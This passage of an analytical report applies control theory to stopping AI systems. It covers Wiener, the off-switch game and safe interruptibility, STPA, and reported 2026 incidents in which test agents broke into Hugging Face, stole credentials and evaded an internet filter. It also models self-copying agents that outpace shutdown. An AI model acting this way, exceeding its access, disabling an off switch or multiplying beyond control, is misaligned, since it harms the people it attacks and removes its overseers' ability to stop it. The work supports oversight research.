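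Before choosing how large a part to halt, engineers should calculate what the rest of the system will do without it. European grid operators already plan for the loss of any single important line or power station. That isn't enough if many units share a trip setting, a software version or a data source, because they may all stop together. Planners should count all such units as one and check that the system survives losing them. If it can't, they should vary the settings or have a replacement ready. For example, a solar plant that helps hold down the voltage should not disconnect for high voltage unless its equipment is in danger or other equipment can take over.

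Small and large stops can work together if the small ones have time to take effect. A broker might block one program at a low limit and all its own trading at a higher one, leaving a market-wide halt to the exchange. In China, the thresholds for pausing and closing the market were so close that the pause had almost no chance to work before the market closed.

The restart also needs a plan, as it did for the halted fleet of driverless cars. Exchanges often reopen a stock with an auction, which collects buy and sell orders before setting a price, so that the first few orders don't move the price sharply. Grid operators reconnect power stations and customers in small blocks, keeping supply and demand in balance. If everything returned at once, it could set off the same stops again.

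## Applying the argument to AI systems

An AI system can be either the controller or the plant in a control loop. When it steers a car or sends orders to an exchange, it is the controller, and the checks in the earlier sections apply to it as to any other controller. When people train it, restrict it or try to switch it off, it is the plant. Most writers who apply control theory to AI mean this second case, which is much harder to analyse because nobody has an equation for how such a system behaves.

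### Wiener's argument from speed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that, contrary to common belief, people may be unable to interfere with a machine even though they built it. He cited a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using records of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. He thought people might eventually understand any such machine, but their criticism would come too late to matter if understanding it took longer than the machine took to finish its task.

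Wiener pointed out that human action is itself feedback. A person who can change a machine's course also has to know when to do it. He compared someone without that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but send no signals about their position, so the patient cannot stand. If a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

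Control theory treats these as two separate requirements. A plant is controllable if the actuators can move it from any state to any other, and observable if the measurements are enough to work out its state. The following plant is neither if the only sensor reads x₂:

dx₁/dt = 0.5·x₁
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u

The input u has no effect on x₁, which doubles every 1.39 seconds while the readings of x₂ look perfect. Adding an actuator for x₁ would make the plant controllable, but the operator still wouldn't know when to use it. Likewise, people who have an off switch for an AI system but no way to monitor it don't know when to use the switch.

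Wiener also describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example supports Wiener's point about information better than his point about speed. As the calculation of deadlines showed, a machine's speed matters only if the harm is fast too, and unsold bottles pile up slowly. The owner could have avoided the loss by comparing production with sales.

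Wiener concluded that when a machine's actions are too fast and irrevocable for anyone to interrupt, people had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Researchers now call this the alignment problem.

### Limiting closed-loop AI

Worley's forum post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* proposes restricting closed-loop AI systems, meaning those that can observe the results of their actions and change their behaviour to do better. An open-loop system needs someone else to improve it, which gives that person a chance to object. The restriction would probably be a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, and especially on AI that improves itself or trains other AI. Worley guesses that this might make people 20% safer, but doesn't derive the figure.

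If each round of self-improvement takes a day of computing and makes an AI system 10% more capable, its capability doubles every 7.3 days. Adding a six-day human review to each round lengthens the doubling time to 51 days and lets the reviewer refuse any round. But if the reviewer approves every round without understanding it, the review only slows the growth.

Worley admits several problems with the proposal. No real system is completely open-loop, and two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together. A language model with fixed weights (the numbers set by training) can still react to results through its memory of a conversation. A closed-loop system might also appear open-loop until it is too late to control it.

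A commenter with knowledge of process control replied that industry has used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s. Engineers keep these systems safe by limiting how far, how fast and in which direction they may change each setting. Another commenter objected that the proposal makes the AI safe by crippling it. Worley accepted this and described it as a way for governments to deliberately reduce capabilities.

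Control theory supports the process-control reply. Feedback from results is not dangerous in itself, and a driverless car needs it to stay on the road. Worley's case is stronger for systems that rewrite their own control law, because test results for the old law may not hold for the new one. A rule could restrict such changes without restricting ordinary feedback, and it could adopt the process engineers' limits on the size and rate of each change.

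### Formal control theory for alignment

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, wants control theory to be central to alignment research. He sees two gaps in that research. Most results concern particular models and are hard to generalise, and there is no common scheme for describing how different safeguards affect each other. To address the second gap, he proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from computer hardware through training and outputs to law and society. A flaw in one layer can undermine a safeguard in another, as when a badly designed data pipeline undermines a good output filter.

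For the first gap he offers a toy model of training:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise
y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the correction the developers apply at each step, and y is a safety score, such as a measure of toxic language. The list c sets how much each weight contributes to the score. Standard methods then give the best estimate of the weights and the best correction, with a proof that using the two together minimizes the expected cost.

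The proof assumes away most of the difficulty. Without corrections, the weights in this model change only through noise, so the plant has a growth rate of zero and deviations don't compound. A single score also reveals only one combination of the weights. If there are two weights and the score depends only on the first, noise accumulates undetected in the second, and after 1,000 steps the variance of the error is 1,000 times that of a single step. With more than one weight, the steady estimate that the proof needs generally doesn't exist. Developers can read the weights directly, but they lack the formula that connects billions of weights to behaviour, which is known and linear in the toy model.

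Perrier answers the objection that modern AI is too large and too nonlinear for such methods by saying that stochastic and robust control were made for uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still give useful bounds. He is right about the methods, but robust control needs a limit on how wrong the model can be, and he gives no such limit for a language model. He also responds to the objection that AI systems exploit loopholes in any formal goal. He says this affects every method based on optimisation, but that does not solve the problem.

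Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, are more cautious about applying control theory to AI. Control theory starts from explicit equations, whereas a neural network's behaviour is only implicit in its weights. Many AI systems are also fixed mappings from input to output, while stability in control theory describes how a system changes over time. They note that some tools do carry over, such as safety filters for certain systems. Switching to a traditional controller when a threshold is crossed can be used more widely, but it limits what the AI can do.

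Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which mostly detects and corrects them afterwards. Control needs a known system and enough feedback. An automatic fuel injector meets both conditions and runs safely at speeds no person could supervise. They argue that it is impossible to design controls to limit a system's failures if nobody has limited what it may do or where it operates. Adding a person who approves each decision may not help, because some systems include people only to satisfy a formal requirement.

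### Analysing loss of control without equations

Engineers who can't write down a plant's equations can still map who controls what and ask how each action could go wrong. In industries such as aviation, they do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They list the losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions and work out what could cause each one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to AI, treating human operators as the controller and the AI system as part of what they control.

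STPA distinguishes four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and the accidents in earlier sections include all of them.

| What goes wrong | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts when action is needed | Knight Capital's staff left the faulty router connected |
| Someone acts when they should not | The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling |
| The action comes at the wrong time | The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut out the trim motor when the nose-down trim was already too great |
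| The action lasts for the wrong time | The Cruise car stopped, then moved off after a twentieth of a second |

Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to avoid with AI, because it can act much faster than its operators. They also list causes that wouldn't apply to a faulty valve. The operators may know less than the system they supervise, or their organisation may depend on it. In one scenario, the AI's goals differ from those its designers intended, and it obeys a kill switch only when doing so doesn't interfere with its own goals.

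The analysis covers one human controller and one AI system in operation. It leaves out groups of AI agents and systems that improve themselves, and the team calls its use for much more advanced AI an open question. STPA also doesn't calculate how likely a failure is or how much time remains to stop it. But developers can use it today without knowing a growth rate, and they may discover that a planned system has no workable means of control before they build it.

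Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, treat the ability to stop an AI system as a goal separate from alignment. Alignment shapes what a system usually does, while they define controllability as the ability of authorised people to halt, override, redirect or restrict it when its usual behaviour isn't good enough. In 900 high-risk tasks, agents running on GPT-5.2, a since-superseded model, continued with the forbidden activity 63% of the time, and two sets of added safeguards lowered this only to 58% and 59%.

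Li and colleagues reject the reply that better alignment will solve the problem, since people most need a way to stop an agent when alignment has failed. They propose putting a separate layer between the agent and its tools, so the agent cannot send an e-mail or run a program unless that layer passes the action on. This resembles the gate Knight needed between its router and the exchanges. They present the layer as a design to aim for and have not tested it. They acknowledge that it could block useful work and raise disputes about who may give the orders.

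*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and subsystems whose goals fit the overall one. By this definition, AI that is far from superintelligent can cause people to lose control, even without gaining control of anything itself. If AI disrupts the food supply, for instance, people have lost some control even if they can switch off every AI system involved.

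They add that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a shop whose ordering system fails can buy from another supplier. The outcome depends on whether such failures die out, as disturbances do in a stable plant, or spread to the levels above. Someone would have to measure this for each system, because it can't be settled by definition.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

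In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below show how long each company took to notice and respond. They come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

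| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| By 16 | Hugging Face has detected and contained the attack |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses it without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI gets in touch about it |
| 19 | OpenAI identifies a related attack on Artifactory, a store for software packages, and starts revoking credentials |
| 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that its own agents were responsible |
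| 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |

The first thing to check is what happens when the controller is off. Nobody depended on the test agents, so stopping them carried little risk. But switching off an agent doesn't cancel the passwords and keys it has stolen, so someone had to revoke those separately.

OpenAI was far too slow to serve as the override. It started revoking credentials eight days after the attack and recognised the connection after nine. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents seem to have had several days of unhindered internet access, and Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The exact length of the attack is less certain, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected the duration it had given.

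Hugging Face could act sooner because it could block access to its own systems without knowing whose agents were attacking, as an exchange can block a broker's orders without finding the faulty program. But it couldn't stop the agents from attacking anyone else. OpenAI could have stopped them everywhere, but didn't know what they had done. Even after the companies were in contact on 16 July, connecting the two investigations took four more days.

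An easy improvement might be to give every agent an identifier that outsiders could trace to its operator. A victim could then immediately report the agent to someone able to stop it. An agent that was already breaking rules might hide its identifier, so the operator's network would have to add it where the agent could not remove it.

OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Those dates cover the attack but not the week in which OpenAI worked out that it was responsible, which matters most for judging its ability to stop its agents.

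### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after the intrusion it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and the company began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations involving outside systems and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It continued to release models, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

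OpenAI's second pause was broader. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India attributed this to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. As worded, the pause did not cover work without tools or less capable models. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, but gave no date. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

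These pauses show that a developer can stop its own training when it decides to, which is the easiest case. Saved weights don't change while the computers are off, so a paused training run is a plant with a growth rate of zero. The developer loses time and money but can restart from the same point. The pauses did not test whether anyone could quickly stop a model that thousands of businesses already use, or whether an outsider could stop a developer who refused. Other companies also remained free to continue.

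A pause helps only if something changes before the restart. The September incident came less than a month after OpenAI's largest run resumed, which suggests that the safeguards added in August were incomplete. It doesn't prove that the first pause achieved nothing, since more incidents might have happened without it.

### What the law and the standard require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the "stop" button requirement from the first section, does not apply yet because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

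Article 14 requires oversight that fits the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must build in the oversight measures or specify them for the organisation that uses the system. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware that they may trust it too much. But the article doesn't set a maximum time for a stop to take effect or specify how much authority the overseer needs compared with the system, so a provider could satisfy the wording with a stop button that works too late.

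The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 probably would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even if it had been in force.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm. An overseer needs the understanding to recognise a problem and the means to change what happens. The paper proposes separate layers of oversight for single outputs, for the system's behaviour over time, and for compliance with the law. For example, a radiologist might correct one scan report but would not see most failures that build up slowly, so a developer would watch for a gradual decline across thousands of reports.

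ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability from the first section, is closer to what a control engineer would ask for. It covers whether an outsider can observe the system's state, the time and resources a transfer of control takes, how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, and how to test the result. It is voluntary, and following it does not give developers the legal presumption of conformity that comes with the EU's harmonised standards. Designers must still work out for themselves how much time and authority a stop needs.

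### No agreed state and no growth rate

The calculations in earlier sections began with a deviation x and a growth rate a. Nobody has defined either for an AI system in general. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so G remains shorthand. They add that a growing gap doesn't prove control is inadequate, because there may still be enough margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

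The cut-out deadline can't be calculated for the Hugging Face case because nobody knows which quantity's growth rate to use for a. If an override is twice as strong as the controller, the deadline is 1.10/a, so a nine-day response is in time only if a is below 0.12 per day, which means a doubling time of at least 5.7 days. The quantity could be the number of systems the agents had entered, the credentials they held or the damage they had done, and each might grow at a different rate or not at all. The published models of AI agents in finance also rely on illustrative numbers.

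This is a strong objection to any claim that control theory proves a particular AI system unstoppable, or safe. But the approach still has some use, because designers can impose limits where they can't measure growth. Suppose a gate lets an agent open at most ten new outside connections an hour. In nine days the agent can open up to 2,160, however capable it is. If a monitor stops it within five minutes, it can open at most ten. This calculation requires only the limit and the response time, both of which the operator can measure in a drill, but it assumes that the gate counts every route out.

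### A system that models its overseer

The presence of cut-out switches in the cockpit did not change how MCAS behaved, but an AI system might behave differently because people can stop it, if it can predict when they will intervene. Two results from AI research describe when this happens.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot is unsure whether the person would want the action. Suppose the action is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the robot puts the chance that it is good at 60%. Acting at once is worth 0.6·10 − 0.4·10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, proposing the action is worth 0.6·10 = 6 on average, because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones. The robot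 therefore has a reason not to disable the off switch.

The robot has less reason to wait if the person makes mistakes or the robot becomes more certain. With these payoffs, waiting is better than acting only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Highest error rate at which waiting is still better |
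|---|---|
| 60% | 40% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% |

An overconfident robot is the most likely to bypass its overseer, even if it shares the person's goals. This result is a theorem about a game, and it depends on the robot being uncertain about what people want and caring about the answer. Nobody has shown that current training methods reliably produce either.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines what a system learns from being stopped. In one example, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. If the robot averages its rewards, it may learn to stay indoors because its outdoor work keeps being cut short. The paper proves that some learning methods avoid this. Q-learning, for instance, values each action as if the best available action will follow,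 even when an interruption forces a different one, so in the long run interruptions don't change what it learns. The proof requires the robot to keep trying every option, and it offers little reassurance about a language model whose training text already describes off switches.

Many of the earlier limits assumed that the controller pushes outwards as hard as it can, so they also apply to an AI system that works against its overseer, provided its authority stays fixed. The limits fail if the system can increase its authority, disable the switch or falsify the readings. The stop should therefore work through something the system can't reach, such as its power supply or the network's access controls, and the monitor should not depend on what the system reports about itself.

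### Copies and dependence

A single switch stops a single program. If an AI system has copied itself to 100 machines and each stop works 99% of the time, the chance of stopping all of them is only 37%. The survivors can then copy themselves again. Let N be the number of copies, g the rate at which each makes new ones, and U the number that people can shut down per hour:

dN/dt = g·N − U

If an AI system's copies multiply exponentially and people can stop them only at a limited rate, the problem has the same form as the unstable plant with a limited actuator, so it has the same point of no return. If the copies double every 6.9 hours (g = 0.1 per hour) and people can stop five an hour, people can still eliminate them while there are fewer than 50. Above 50, the copies multiply faster than people can stop them.

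The equation also shows a better way to stop the copies. They usually share a resource, such as a stolen password, a cloud account or a source of computing power, and cutting it off stops many of them at once. Operators should find out in advance which resources their agents share and who can cut them off. Cutting off a resource won't work if the copies have found others, and an outage of a shared service would also stop many harmless programs.

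People may also hesitate to stop a system because they depend on it. Barrett and colleagues list this dependence among the causes of losing control. Suppose a stop costs C and prevents a loss of L if the system is faulty. An operator who weighs the two will stop the system only when the chance of a fault exceeds C/L. If a fault would cost $100 million and a stop costs $1 million, that threshold is 1%. If the business comes to rely on the system and a stop now costs $30 million, the threshold rises to 30%. Gathering enough evidence to reach the higher threshold takes time, so dependence delays the stop even if the stop button works.

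A hospital that replaces its scheduling staff with an AI system depends on that system to operate, just as aircraft designed without natural stability depend on their flight controllers. The hospital can avoid this dependence by keeping a simpler fallback and running on it regularly, which also shows how much disruption stopping the AI would cause. This gives up some of the savings that made the AI attractive, and competitors that don't maintain a fallback will have lower costs.

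### Which results are theorems and which are analogies

How the argument applies to an AI system depends on whether the system controls a plant with a known model or is itself the thing people want to control.

| Result | AI steering a plant with a known model | People controlling an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| An actuator can't bring an unstable plant back from beyond U/a | Theorem for the linear model, whatever the controller | Analogy, until someone defines and measures U and a |
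| A plant needs a minimum flow of information to be stabilised | Theorem for linear plants | Analogy |
| Bode's integral | Theorem only for linear controllers, which most neural networks are not | Does not apply |
| Switching between two stable loops can cause instability | Proved by example | A reason to test handovers |
| Detection, decision, actuation and effect must fit within the deadline | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, but someone has to estimate the deadline |

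The limit U/a depends on the plant and its actuators, so it applies however intelligent the controller is. A more intelligent controller can help only by keeping the plant away from that limit. The same is true of a person or a second AI system acting as the override.

If an AI system that runs a chemical plant can act only through the plant's valves, the size of those valves limits its control authority, and engineers can rely on the theorems of control theory. Once it can also change its own program, persuade an operator or reach the safety system over the network, its authority no longer has a known limit. Engineers can restore the limit by removing those other routes, for example by wiring the safety system separately and giving the AI no means to alter it.
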